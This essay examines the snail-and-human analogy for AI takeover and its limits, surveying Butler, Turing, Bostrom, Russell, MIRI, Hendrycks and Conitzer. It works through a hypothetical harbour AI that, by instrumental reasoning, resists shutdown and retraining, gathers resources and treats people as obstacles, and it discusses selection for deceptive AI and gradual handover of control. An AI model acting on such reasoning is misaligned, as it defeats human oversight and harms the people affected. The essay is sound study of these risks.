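# The snail-and-human analogy for losing control to a superintelligence, and its limits

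## What the comparison between snails and humans claims

In the snail-and-human analogy for artificial intelligence (AI), humans are to a superintelligence roughly as snails are to humans. A superintelligence is a hypothetical machine far more capable than any person at almost every mental task. People who use the analogy conclude that humans would lose control over what happens to them, even if the machine hated nobody. Others have made a similar argument with ants, rats, chickens, chimpanzees and gorillas. The choice of animal matters, though, and people use these comparisons to make several different arguments.

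A common garden snail shelters under a flowerpot on dry days and comes out when the ground is damp to eat whatever grows within crawling distance. Nearly everything in that routine depends on a gardener. The snail eats well if she plants lettuces, loses its food and shelter in one afternoon if she paves over the bed, and probably dies if she scatters slug pellets. It can smell food, feel a touch and pull back into its shell, but it cannot represent a plan for a patio or the fact that somebody put bait in the pellets on purpose.

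### Three claims in one garden

People draw three claims from a case like this. The power claim is that the more intelligent party ends up deciding the fate of the less intelligent one, just as the gardener decides whether the snail has anywhere to live. The incomprehension claim is that the less intelligent party cannot conceive of what the more intelligent one can do, just as the snail has no notion of a patio. The indifference claim is that the stronger party harms the weaker one without malice, as a side effect of pursuing its own aims. The gardener, for example, only wanted somewhere to put a table.

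The comparison usually combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) summarizes the popular chimpanzee version, which it then disputes, as the claims that AI will be qualitatively more powerful than humans and that its actions will be as inscrutable to them as science and politics are to chimps.

Power, incomprehension and indifference do not always occur together. When parents decide to move the family abroad, their twelve-year-old daughter does not get to decide, even though she understands what moving means and her parents may have agonised over how it will affect her. The plague bacterium could not conceive of anything a fourteenth-century physician knew or did, but this gave the physician no control over it. A dye works might pollute a river because treating the waste costs money, out of indifference to the villagers downstream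 rather than any wish to hurt them. The villagers could still stop it if they understood the chemistry and had the power to win in court.

Building the patio fits the indifference claim, but using slug pellets does not, because the gardener who buys them wants the snails dead. She may bear them no grudge, and she would leave them alone if they didn't eat her lettuces. Somebody who says that AI might treat humans as gardeners treat snails could have either case in mind. The two need different evidence, since the patio case requires only an AI with large projects and no regard for people, while the pellet case requires an AI to which people are a nuisance.

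The analogy depends mostly on the power claim. If a machine were incomprehensible and indifferent to people but not more powerful than them, it might do a lot of damage, but people could still switch it off. If humans could understand a more powerful machine, it could still displace them while they followed every step, much as a club chess player can follow, move by move, how a grandmaster is beating him. Incomprehension matters because humans would then have no warning. If the machine were not indifferent, it might be kind, but humans would depend on its kindness. Indifference matters because it means a machine without malice is not necessarily safe.

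### What the words mean

In this debate "intelligence" usually means the ability to achieve goals across many different environments. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned that phrase into a formula in 2007. They wrote the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ. V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simpler environments count for more. Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because no procedure computes K in general. The formula is useful mainly for making the definition's consequences clear. A high score requires doing well across many environments, so a snail that does very well only in damp gardens scores low. Feelings, wisdom and good intentions do not count. Because the result is a single number,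 anybody who adopts the definition has already assumed that snails, humans and machines fit on one scale.

Not everyone accepts this. Smith (2026) argues in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* that humans will lose that position within a couple of years, and arguably already have, but he concedes that intelligence, unlike distance and time, has no unarguable measure. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* presents a nonlinear model instead. Under this model, an excellent score on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, does not justify assumptions about broad ability, and a silly mistake does not rule out outstanding general intelligence.

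The standard definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The requirement of "virtually all" domains excludes a chess program that no human can beat, as well as a system that outclasses every mathematician but cannot plan a journey or judge the mood of a group. Bostrom's domains include social skills and strategy as well as science, so people who worry about superintelligence take little comfort from the argument that cleverness alone is not enough to win elections.

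In this argument, power is the ability to achieve one's aims, even when others resist. A snail has some power by this definition, because it wants the seedlings and sometimes gets them despite the gardener's efforts. The claim about power concerns who prevails on large questions, such as whether there is a flower bed.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and humans have no clear way to regain it. This is narrower than the everyday meaning. In an interview with NDTV in September 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that OpenAI had lost control of AI systems that broke into another company, Hugging Face. That is a fair description in ordinary English, but the incident doesn't meet the report's definition,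 because OpenAI afterwards identified the agents as its own and moved to contain them. Russell's larger worry in the same interview, a catastrophe after which humans cannot regain control whatever they do, does meet it.

### From Butler's horses to Hinton's chickens

The comparison is older than the computer. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler published "Darwin among the Machines", a half-satirical newspaper piece in which he predicted that machines would hold the real supremacy over the world, and that people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought people might do rather well out of it, since owners mostly look after useful animals, so his version claims that machines will gain power over people but not that they will harm them.

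Alan Turing, who had read Butler, touched on the same fear in two BBC radio talks in 1951. In one of them he likened the danger from thinking machines to the possibility that the pig or the rat might supersede humans. He said people don't worry about pigs and rats because they have lived beside them for so long without the animals getting much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was much closer, meaning that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. Turing's animals stand for the machines that might overtake humans, whereas in modern comparisons the animal stands for humans.

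The other talk is blunter and doesn't mention animals. Turing said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers, they would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so at some stage people should expect them to take control, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. How seriously he meant this is debatable. Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic*, takes the pig-and-rat remark as Turing poking fun at the fear of runaway machines, with some common sense mixed in. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, dismissed the talk of machines taking control as "comic-strip stuff". But Turing may have been joking and still making a prediction, and in the second talk he makes one plainly, though his reference to a satirical novel leaves some room for doubt.

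*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, usually dated to 1965) explains how machines could come to far surpass people, without comparing either to animals. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and human intelligence would be left far behind in what Good named an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Even so, Good opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building one early. His argument supplies the snail comparison with a reason to expect a very wide gap between machine and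 human intelligence. Somebody who doubts the explosion might still believe in machines somewhat cleverer than people, but has much less reason to compare that gap to the one between humans and snails.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, also used a dog comparison. He told *Omni* magazine in the 1980s that he could picture a time when humans would be to robots what dogs are to humans. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* reads this as a vision of companionship and mutual loyalty. Shannon may have meant that, but people who love their dogs still decide when the dogs eat, breed and die, so the comparison still implies that robots would have power over humans.

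Since then most people who want to make the power claim have used great apes. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that human fate would likewise depend on a machine superintelligence. Russell later named this the "gorilla problem". Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), adds tigers, arguing that both animals are physically fiercer than people but survive only if people let them. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* traces a chimpanzee version to a 2017 reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, to the AI researcher François Chollet. The post calls the comparison compelling but questions whether comparisons with other animals would support the same conclusion. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), argues that chimpanzees, if they had the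 choice, should be careful about building humans, and that humans should be careful about building agents more intelligent than themselves. He also notes that human control over other species has limits, and that people can dispute whether intelligence best explains it.

Writers who want to illustrate incomprehension tend to choose simpler animals, though Russell stayed with chimpanzees when he told NDTV that they could not grasp how humans might make them extinct. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, warned at a festival in Tenerife that machines might come to understand things as far beyond people as prime numbers are beyond rats, the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported. An essay in Nautilus uses the example of an ant, which has no idea what it is like to have a mind like Einstein's.

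The same essay presents "benign neglect" as the best that humans could hope for from a vastly superior machine. Indifference is the good outcome here, whereas the usual claim treats it as the danger. The biophysicist Gregory Stock comes closer to the usual claim in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (Stock, 2026). He does not believe the doomsday stories, but he grants that within 200 years humans might seem like ants to superintelligences, which could dispose of them "even inadvertently". He then asks how much people worry about a hornet nest they destroy. But people destroy hornet nests on purpose, so his example has shifted from accidental to deliberate killing.

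Hinton's comparison with chickens fits none of the three claims well. He said at the same festival that people think they are smarter than chickens and therefore do not consider them deserving of rights. His point was about moral standing, and he went on to question whether intelligence should determine who has more of it. Farmers are also not indifferent to chickens, since they want the eggs and the meat.

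| Animal | Who used it, and when | What the example was for |
|---|---|---|
| Snail | No writer in particular | All three claims, across a very wide gap |
| Ant | Nautilus, undated; Stock, 2026 | Incomprehension in the essay; indifference in Stock's book |
| Rat | Turing, 1951; Hinton, 2026 | Turing: humans overtaken, with the rat as the machine. Hinton: incomprehension |
| Chicken | Hinton, 2026 | Moral standing; nearest to indifference |
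| Chimpanzee | Yudkowsky, 2017; Carlsmith, 2022; Russell, 2026 | Power for Yudkowsky and Carlsmith; incomprehension for Russell |
| Gorilla | Bostrom, 2014; Russell, 2019; Hendrycks, 2023 | Power |

### What the choice of animal changes

Unlike the gorilla analogy, which is associated with Russell, the snail analogy is not associated with any particular author. It makes the same point as the ant analogy, except that gardeners and snails meet daily and want the same lettuces.

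Comparing humans to snails assumes a particular gap in intelligence between AI and humans. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), relays Yudkowsky's argument that people judge such gaps badly. They picture the step from mouse to chimpanzee as about equal to the step from an ordinary person to Einstein, but by number of neurons, the evolutionary work involved or performance on various tasks, the first is immense and the second trivial. A snail is even further from humans than a mouse is. An AI that exceeded people only as much as Einstein exceeded his neighbours would not put them in anything like a snail's position, so choosing a snail is a forecast about how far AI will go, and that forecast needs its own defence.

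The gorilla analogy requires no such forecast, which is its great advantage. Gorillas and humans had a common ancestor perhaps ten million years ago and still have much the same hands, senses and family life, though gorillas are far stronger. The difference between them looks modest next to the one between a person and a snail, yet it has gone together with gorillas' near-total dependence on humans. Someone using this analogy can therefore argue that a machine need not be enormously ahead of people to end up deciding what becomes of them. The snail analogy can't support that conclusion, because the effect of a huge gap implies nothing about the effect of a small one. But the snail is the better analogy for incomprehension, because a gorilla can recognise a hunter and flee or charge, while a snail has no idea that there are hunters.

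Snails never controlled their surroundings in the sense in which humans do, so the gardener took no control away from them. They were living in leaf litter, at the mercy of drought, thrushes and beetles, long before anybody planted a garden. Gorillas did lose something, because they once had wider forests and no rival that could clear them. This difference matters because the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control depends on whether humans could regain it, and a party can only regain what it once had. The snail analogy illustrates how things might stand after humans lose control, but it explains very little about how they would lose it.

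A comparison between "humans" and "AI" has to make clear whether it is about individuals or whole groups, because the stronger party may not be the same in both cases. Tigers are an example. Smith writes that his pet rabbit once bit his finger by accident, that he would be dead if it had been a tiger, and that this is why people mostly keep pets weaker than themselves. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* instead presents the tiger as the weaker party, whose survival depends on people. Both descriptions are accurate, since one person in a room with a tiger is in serious danger, while humans as a species endanger tigers as a species.

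Even the gorilla is an imperfect analogy for humans losing control, because it had territory but never ran anything its rivals needed to exist. Humans currently own the data centres, supply the electricity and can still turn machines off, so they would start from a much better position than any animal in the table ever held, and would have more to lose.

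## The case that a more capable species takes control

Roughly ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally started the line that led to humans. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell imagines asking gorillas about this. He supposes they would be very negative, because their species now has no future beyond what humans allow. He then defines the gorilla problem as whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines substantially more intelligent than they are (passage quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*). In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), Russell had already told readers to imagine being a gorilla and ask whether their ancestors should have produced humans. He admitted that the comparison is inexact, since gorillas didn't design humans on purpose.

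According to the Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), a summary of Nick Bostrom's book, other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans are dominant because they have cleverer brains. Bostrom argues that a machine with an even better brain could likewise become very powerful. He adds that humans have one advantage over gorillas, because they get to make the first move.

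The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this the "second species" argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Ngo thinks humans control more of the world than any other species because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. If AIs become better than people at those tasks and don't want to obey, humans might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo defends a cautious form of the argument, which is that there is a significant chance of this happening without a concerted effort to prevent it.

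The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, is much less cautious. MIRI's *The problem* (2025) predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. MIRI's research leadership puts the probability above 90% unless governments step in soon. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue the same thesis in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025.

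### The premises and who defends them

These writers differ a lot in confidence, but they share a short argument:

1. Humans decide the fate of other species.
2. They can do so because of their cognitive abilities, not their physical strength.
3. AI may come to exceed humans in those abilities.
4. So AI would be placed to decide the fate of humans.

Most versions of the argument treat it as obvious that a more capable species takes control. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), says that chimpanzees and other species survive only because humans "deign to allow it", and points to the species that humans have already wiped out. That is a fair description of large, slow-breeding animals, but it may need qualifying for rats, which are hard to get rid of.

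Bostrom and Dan Hendrycks give the fullest defense of the claim that cognitive abilities explain human dominance, and both argue by ruling out strength. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* notes that chimpanzees are about twice as strong as people, pound for pound. This eliminates muscle as the explanation, but it doesn't establish that raw brainpower is the right one. Transpolitica says humans avoid being overwhelmed by gorillas, elephants and tigers through technology, strength of numbers and cunning, and only cunning is a mental ability of a single person. Ngo's wording accounts for this better than Bostrom's, because it names coordination and technology as things that intelligence makes possible. Carlsmith, a sympathetic critic, leaves open whether intelligence is the best explanation.

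Russell also defends the same premise against Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, nobody could then say that humans are smarter than chimpanzees, yet humans would still have control over them. The argument therefore requires only that some set of abilities confers control over others and that machines could become better than humans at that set, not that minds can be completely ranked.

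The arguments for the premise about AI are the most varied. Smith argues that AI systems do things most people cannot, such as winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, getting top marks in graduate classes and solving open problems in mathematics. He answers the objection that AI doesn't think as people do by saying that a submarine doesn't paddle its fins but still goes faster than any fish. MIRI argues that nothing in particular stops progress at the human level. It cites the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which went from knowing nothing about the game to playing it better than any human in three days, without seeing any human games. It adds that the birth canal limited the size of human brains, because widening it too far would have interfered with walking upright, whereas engineers who want ten times the computing power can sometimes just connect ten times as many chips.

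Go is a favourable example for this argument because a program can play itself millions of times and find out at once who won. Anyone trying to build a better vaccine or run a country has to wait for results. MIRI's researchers partly concede this, saying that a civilisation thinking 10,000 times faster than ours would not develop technology 10,000 times faster, just as a car that was 100 times faster would not make grocery shopping 100 times quicker. They still expect such a civilisation to advance extraordinarily quickly, because fast thinkers can use planning and simulation to avoid many slow tests. But the premise as written only requires that AI *may* exceed human abilities, and very few people in the debate now deny that.

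Geoffrey Hinton makes the same case without setting out premises. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* quotes his remark that there is "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. He has since taken to asking audiences how many examples they know. He usually allows one, a baby controlling its mother by crying.

There are plenty of other cases within one species of a less capable party directing a more capable one. Harry Truman was far worse at physics than Robert Oppenheimer, but Truman decided what to do with the bomb. Managers routinely direct engineers who are cleverer than they are. However, these gaps are tiny compared with the one between a human and a gorilla, and Truman had physicists, lawyers and generals of his own. Hinton is asking about large gaps, and nearly all the evidence about those comes from a single dominant species, humans.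 Even a long list of animals that humans control would therefore be closer to one example than to fifty.

### Being able to take control and taking it

Smith ends the free part of his essay by warning that "we'll all be sleeping next to a tiger" for the rest of our lives. Sleeping next to a tiger is dangerous because tigers are both able to kill a person and inclined to kill things of about that size. A carthorse could also kill a sleeper but isn't inclined to, and grooms have slept in stables for centuries.

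The four-line argument deals only with AI's ability. It concludes that AI would be in a position to decide the fate of humans, but AI could decide to let humans carry on as before. The comparison with animals does not show that AI would have a motive to harm humans, because humans had both the ability and a motive to harm other species from the start. People could clear the gorillas' forest, and they also wanted timber and farmland. History has no example of a species that was vastly more capable than its neighbours but had no use for anything they needed, so there is no precedent for how such a species would behave.

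MIRI argues first that a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended) would be motivated to disempower humans, and then that it would be able to. To support the second claim, MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a bare minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times normal speed. Each week would then contain about two hundred years of thinking. MIRI expects such a nation to beat the rest of the world for the same reason a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one. The comparison assumes that the nation can turn its ideas into weapons and factories before anybody stops it, which depends on how much access people have given it.

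It is harder to show that a more capable species would have a motive to take control than to show that it could. In the snail-and-human analogy, the motive needs no explanation, since everybody knows that gardeners want lettuces. Anyone who applies the analogy to a machine has to explain where the machine's motive would come from.

### How instrumental goals fill the gap

The usual answer goes back to two theses in *The superintelligent will* (Bostrom, 2012). The orthogonality thesis holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Russell gives the example that making a self-driving car a better driver will not cause it to start refusing addresses divisible by 17. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, because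 these help with nearly everything. Transpolitica compares this to the way someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to sail round the world would both like more money.

A port authority could give a very capable AI system the single goal of keeping the harbour channel at least ten metres deep for the next fifty years. Nobody would have given the system any wish to survive or to rule.

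The off switch comes up first. Suppose the system estimates a 95% chance of keeping the channel deep if it stays on. If someone switches it off, the port will go back to its old dredging crews, and the chance falls to 40%. It thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off. Its overall chance of success is then

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895

If the system could ensure that nobody ever switched it off, the figure would be 0.95. Staying on is therefore useful to it, but only for the sake of the channel. Russell says that death isn't bad for a machine in itself, but "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead".

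The same reasoning applies when the engineers want to change the system's goal. To save money, they might decide to retrain it to accept a shallower channel in bad years. A successor that tolerates silt would serve the system's current goal little better than no successor, so the system has a reason to avoid retraining as well.

More dredgers, survey boats, electricity and computing power would also each raise the system's 95% chance of success a little. Extra resources would always be of some use, because some risk always remains, such as a freak storm or a strike at the fuel depot.

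Finally, other people become obstacles to the system's goal. Much of the silt comes from ploughed fields upstream, and the river would run clearer if the farms went back to forest. The farmers are therefore a cause of silt, and the port's managers, if they object, are a cause of interruptions. MIRI makes the same point with the example of a machine that has to move a ball up a hill, where people in the way are obstacles in the same sense that a wall is.

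So a system with a dull and apparently harmless goal ends up with reasons to resist shutdown, protect its goal, gather resources and remove people from a river valley, even without hatred, fear or ambition. This conclusion assumes that the system cares only about the channel, plans over decades and considers every available means. These are strong assumptions, and each of them could fail.

MIRI argues that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal. Complicated projects run into unforeseen obstacles, and only a system that keeps returning to its objective will finish them. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which keeps trying to win whatever its opponent does, but changes its tactics instantly when a plan is blocked. Since companies want AI that can finish long projects, MIRI expects them to build systems with this kind of persistence.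 Ngo is less sure. His report treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, made up of traits such as planning, coherence and sensitivity to distant consequences, and argues that training will often reinforce it. An AI system could be quite goal-directed and still let someone switch it off.

The harbour numbers also show when resistance would be a bad plan. Suppose the system can try to disable its switch, and that if the engineers catch it they will certainly turn it off. If it has a chance *p* of getting away with this, its overall chance of success becomes

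0.95*p* + 0.40(1 − *p*)

which beats 0.895 only when *p* is above 0.9. A system that expects people to leave it alone has a lot to lose by making trouble. Instrumental reasoning therefore tells a weak system to cooperate, and recommends resistance only to one that can count on winning. This is how the gap in ability gets back into the argument about motive. It is also why MIRI puts little trust in tests of systems that have no real chance of taking over, and compares them to judging a candidate for high office by how he behaves in a board game when he knows people are watching.

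In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to examine the convergence thesis. He supposes that an agent's basic desires are picked at random and asks which choices it would then tend to make. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that keep more options open later and, as Bostrom predicted, choices that preserve the agent's desires. But he doesn't find that such an agent is more likely than not to promote its own survival, improve its own mind or acquire resources. If he is right, whether several items on Bostrom's list are useful depends on the particular goal, and a harbour happens to be a goal they help with.

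This weakens the claim that *almost any* goal leads to trouble, though how much is less clear. Money and machinery are largely ways of keeping options open, so the third of his biases may still favor gathering resources. Companies also don't pick an AI system's goals at random. People will mostly give powerful systems large practical jobs, for which resources help, though they will also try to train these systems not to seize resources.

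### Pinker, LeCun and the drive to dominate

Some critics of the argument think the drive to dominate is a trait of primates, not of intelligence in general. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Russell quotes, complains that in stories of AI disaster, intelligence comes with "a parochial alpha-male psychology", so very clever robots naturally want to depose their masters. The AI researcher Yann LeCun similarly says that machines will have no self-preservation instinct or jealousy unless people build these in.

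This view has a sound basis in biology. In species that live in groups, high-ranking animals often get more food and more mates, so natural selection favours those that seek rank. A solitary animal has less use for rank, however clever it is. Humans come from a long line of group-living apes and tend to picture anything powerful as a powerful ape, but a language model has no such ancestry. On this view, the gorilla is a misleading example because what humans did to gorillas reflects human appetites as well as intelligence.

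Russell replies that the drives will appear even if nobody builds them in, as subgoals of whatever objective people do build in. The harbour system, for example, has no goal involving rank. It would let the port's managers keep their titles, salaries and offices, as long as they could not turn it off. The argument requires a system whose goals use resources that humans also need, and many systems could meet that requirement without seeking rank as an alpha male does.

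I think Russell wins this exchange on the question that Pinker and LeCun actually raised.

The critics are partly right, because an instinct and an instrumental goal behave differently. A male gorilla goes on seeking rank even when it does him no good. The harbour system seeks control only where control helps keep the channel deep and the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. People could therefore try to give AI systems goals for which control is hardly worth seeking, such as small jobs with a deadline and a budget. MIRI answers that a system safe enough to do no harm, such as one buried underground with no network connection, would also be useless, and that people are building AI because they want it to change the world. The value of limiting goals in this way depends largely on how far useful work requires large, open-ended goals, and MIRI's example of a buried computer is too extreme to settle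 that.

Hendrycks gives a different reply. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* accepts that a drive to dominate comes from evolution, but argues that AI systems will go through a kind of natural selection too, because companies will copy the ones that do well and drop the rest. One firm might tell its system never to break the law, while a less responsible rival tells its own not to get caught. The rival's system has more options, so it will tend to do better, and over time the population will fill up with systems that deceive people and seek power. Customers could also select against such systems, since most people would rather not buy an assistant that lies to them. Hendrycks's mechanism works best where buyers cannot see what the system is doing, or can see it and profit from it.

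### Nests, chickens and indifference

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would have to understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell agrees that it might understand this, but says it would not treat those problems as problems, because nothing in its goals refers to them. This is the indifference claim, that a machine could harm people simply because it lacks concern for them, without being malicious or stupid.

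A farmer who mows a meadow in May to make winter silage for her cows will destroy skylark nests with eggs in them, though she has nothing against skylarks. MIRI illustrates the same indifference with crabgrass at a construction site, and imagines a superintelligence expanding its machinery so fast that waste and heat make the Earth uninhabitable within months. That timetable assumes machines that copy themselves at an exponential rate, which nobody has built. The claim about indifference doesn't depend on the timetable, since a slower expansion over the same land would do the same damage.

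Farmed chickens are a different case, because farmers pay close attention to them. Poultry farmers control their birds' feed, light and temperature, and lose money if the birds die early. But they are indifferent to what the chickens would want for themselves, and they send meat birds to slaughter at about six weeks old because that is when the birds are worth most. People kill tens of billions of chickens a year in this way, with very little ill will towards any of them. The species is in no danger of extinction, and far more chickens are alive than there would be if nobody ate them. A more capable party can therefore keep a weaker one alive in enormous numbers and still give it no say in what happens to it.

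Whether humans would end up more like the skylarks or more like the chickens depends partly on whether they would be useful to a superintelligence. Some optimists appeal to the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which someone can gain by trading even with a person who is worse at every job. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still does better to operate and let him type. MIRI replies that trade stops protecting the weaker party once the stronger one has more to gain by overpowering it. Once people had cars, they stopped trading with horses and turned the surplus ones into glue. Hendrycks similarly notes that people cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, which have little to offer in return.

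The horse example also shows how a weaker species can survive. Horses still exist, mostly because some people are fond of them and can afford to keep them. The farmer could likewise leave an unmown strip for the skylarks, and it would cost her very little. The richer the stronger party is, the less it gives up by sparing the weaker one, so a superintelligence that cared about people even slightly might give up little by keeping them alive. Predicting extinction therefore requires believing that its concern for humans would be almost exactly zero, or that it would regard them as a threat. MIRI believes both. It thinks current training methods cannot reliably instil concern for people, and it points out that people could build a second superintelligence with different goals, which would give the first a reason to get rid of humans.

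### Losing control by handing over decisions

Humans could also lose control without anything resembling a conquest. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024), where "x-risk" means existential risk, sets out this route in five steps:

1. AI systems become much more competent than humans at making decisions.
2. People therefore give them most decisions where competence matters.
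3. AI systems can often also take decisions that nobody gave them, because they are good enough at deciding to manipulate situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, humans lose control of the future.
5. If humans don't control the future, it will be bad by human values.

AI Impacts notes that the argument may also work if AI systems are only cheaper or faster than humans, so it doesn't require a gap in intelligence as large as the one between humans and snails. The snail analogy also leaves out the possibility that people will hand control to AI voluntarily. A comparison from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, which AI Impacts quotes, comes much closer. She imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no adult allies. He has to hire somebody to run it, but he can't tell from interviews or references which applicants have his interests at heart and which are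 only pretending. He has all the power at first, but loses it to the person he hires, even though his decision was reasonable.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* describes how a business might gradually hand control to an AI system. At first, the company gives the system detailed descriptions of the advertisements it wants, and staff check every result. After a year without a serious mistake, they stop checking. The company then finds it more efficient to have the system produce a whole new campaign based on what worked before, and later lets it use a bank account and hire people. No decision along the way is obviously foolish. A company that refuses to do the same loses business to its competitors, so even managers who worry about the trend have a reason to follow it.

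AI Impacts also gives the main counterargument, that owning far superior software doesn't generally seem to disempower people, even when the software makes many "decisions" in carrying out their wishes. This is a strong objection to the fourth step. A thermostat makes many more decisions about the heating than the householder does, but nobody thinks it controls the household. Satellite navigation is better than most drivers at choosing a route, but the driver still chooses the destination and will notice if she arrives in the wrong city. Control depends on who sets the aim and whether that person can recognise failure and act on it.

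But in all these examples, software does one job inside a process that people run. The driver can judge her satnav because she knows where Bristol is. Someone who lets an AI system manage a pension for thirty years may not discover a mistake until it is too late to save again, and a minister who uses one to design a tax code may never discover its mistakes. The past record of software is good evidence about similar software, but weaker evidence about systems that run whole processes, choose their own subordinates and design their successors.

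The third step also needs more support than the others. People hand over decisions themselves and could in principle stop. AI systems would take over decisions that nobody gave them only if their aims made this worthwhile, so the step depends on the dispute over instrumental goals. Without it, the argument still describes how people could lose control through competition and habit, but the systems might keep trying to do what people asked. The fifth step would then be much less certain, since humans could still like a future they no longer direct.

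People might still find it hard to take the decisions back. Hendrycks expects AI agents to become part of power grids, financial systems and users' private lives, and switching them off would then do a great deal of damage. A company can quickly dismiss a bad manager if somebody else knows how to do the job, but if only machines have done it for twenty years, there may be no person who knows how.

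## Whether AI could be as far above humans as humans are above snails

The snail analogy rests on a forecast that people could one day understand a machine's plans as little as a snail understands a patio. Nobody has encountered such a machine, so those who expect one and those who don't both argue from indirect evidence, mostly about the history of life, the speed of computers and what it takes to understand something.

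The case for a very wide gap starts from the gap between snails and humans, which evolution produced without planning, from a small common ancestor. Animals with nervous systems have existed for more than 500 million years and *Homo sapiens* for about 300,000, less than a thousandth of that time. The first aeroplane to fly was not a very good one, and it would similarly be an odd coincidence if the first species able to write books about intelligence were also about as intelligent as anything can be.

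Computers are also free of some limits that brains have. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people, hold enormous amounts of data in mind at once and form groups larger and more effective than any human organisation. Engineers can also copy a trained system quickly, while a second surgeon takes as long to train as the first. These are all differences of degree. A large enough difference of degree may become a difference of kind, but that claim needs its own argument, and most of the dispute is about it.

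### What ants would ask of humans

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer assumes this gap and asks what it would mean. No human can give an example of an option that humans could never have thought of, so he makes humans the more intelligent side. He supposes that ants once found a way to make humans serve the ants' interests, as ants understand them, and writes seven short memoirs by humans living under different versions of this arrangement.

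In the first, the ants want help with things they know about. Humans gladly build bridges for the ants' colonies and kill anteaters with spears, and they never study anything else. When the ants start dying in large numbers, the humans have no theory of disease, so they carry on with their tasks while the colonies collapse.

In the second, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters and are free to create more chances to do it. They breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, drop them beside the colonies and spear them, usually before they have eaten many ants. AI safety has many similar stories, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers never wanted. Conitzer adds that the ants could not have foreseen the farms, and that nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards.

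The next three memoirs describe safer arrangements, and in all of them a fungus destroys colonies that humans know how to save. In one, humans may study whatever they like in their spare time, but they still only build and fight for the ants. In another, humans may only pass on information. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infection to them. Conitzer compares this to "Scientist AI", a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that answers questions and does not act in the world. In the third, humans may act on their own theories as long as ants would recognise the action, so they can lead an infected ant away from the colony but can't use an antifungal.

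In the sixth memoir, humans may change anything except the ant hill, which the ants have made sacred. Human laboratories cover Mars and spread through the galaxy, all to protect ants who don't know what a planet is. The ants might have liked to live on other planets in slightly different hills, but the rule forbids that. In the seventh, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand the offer would be a different creature.

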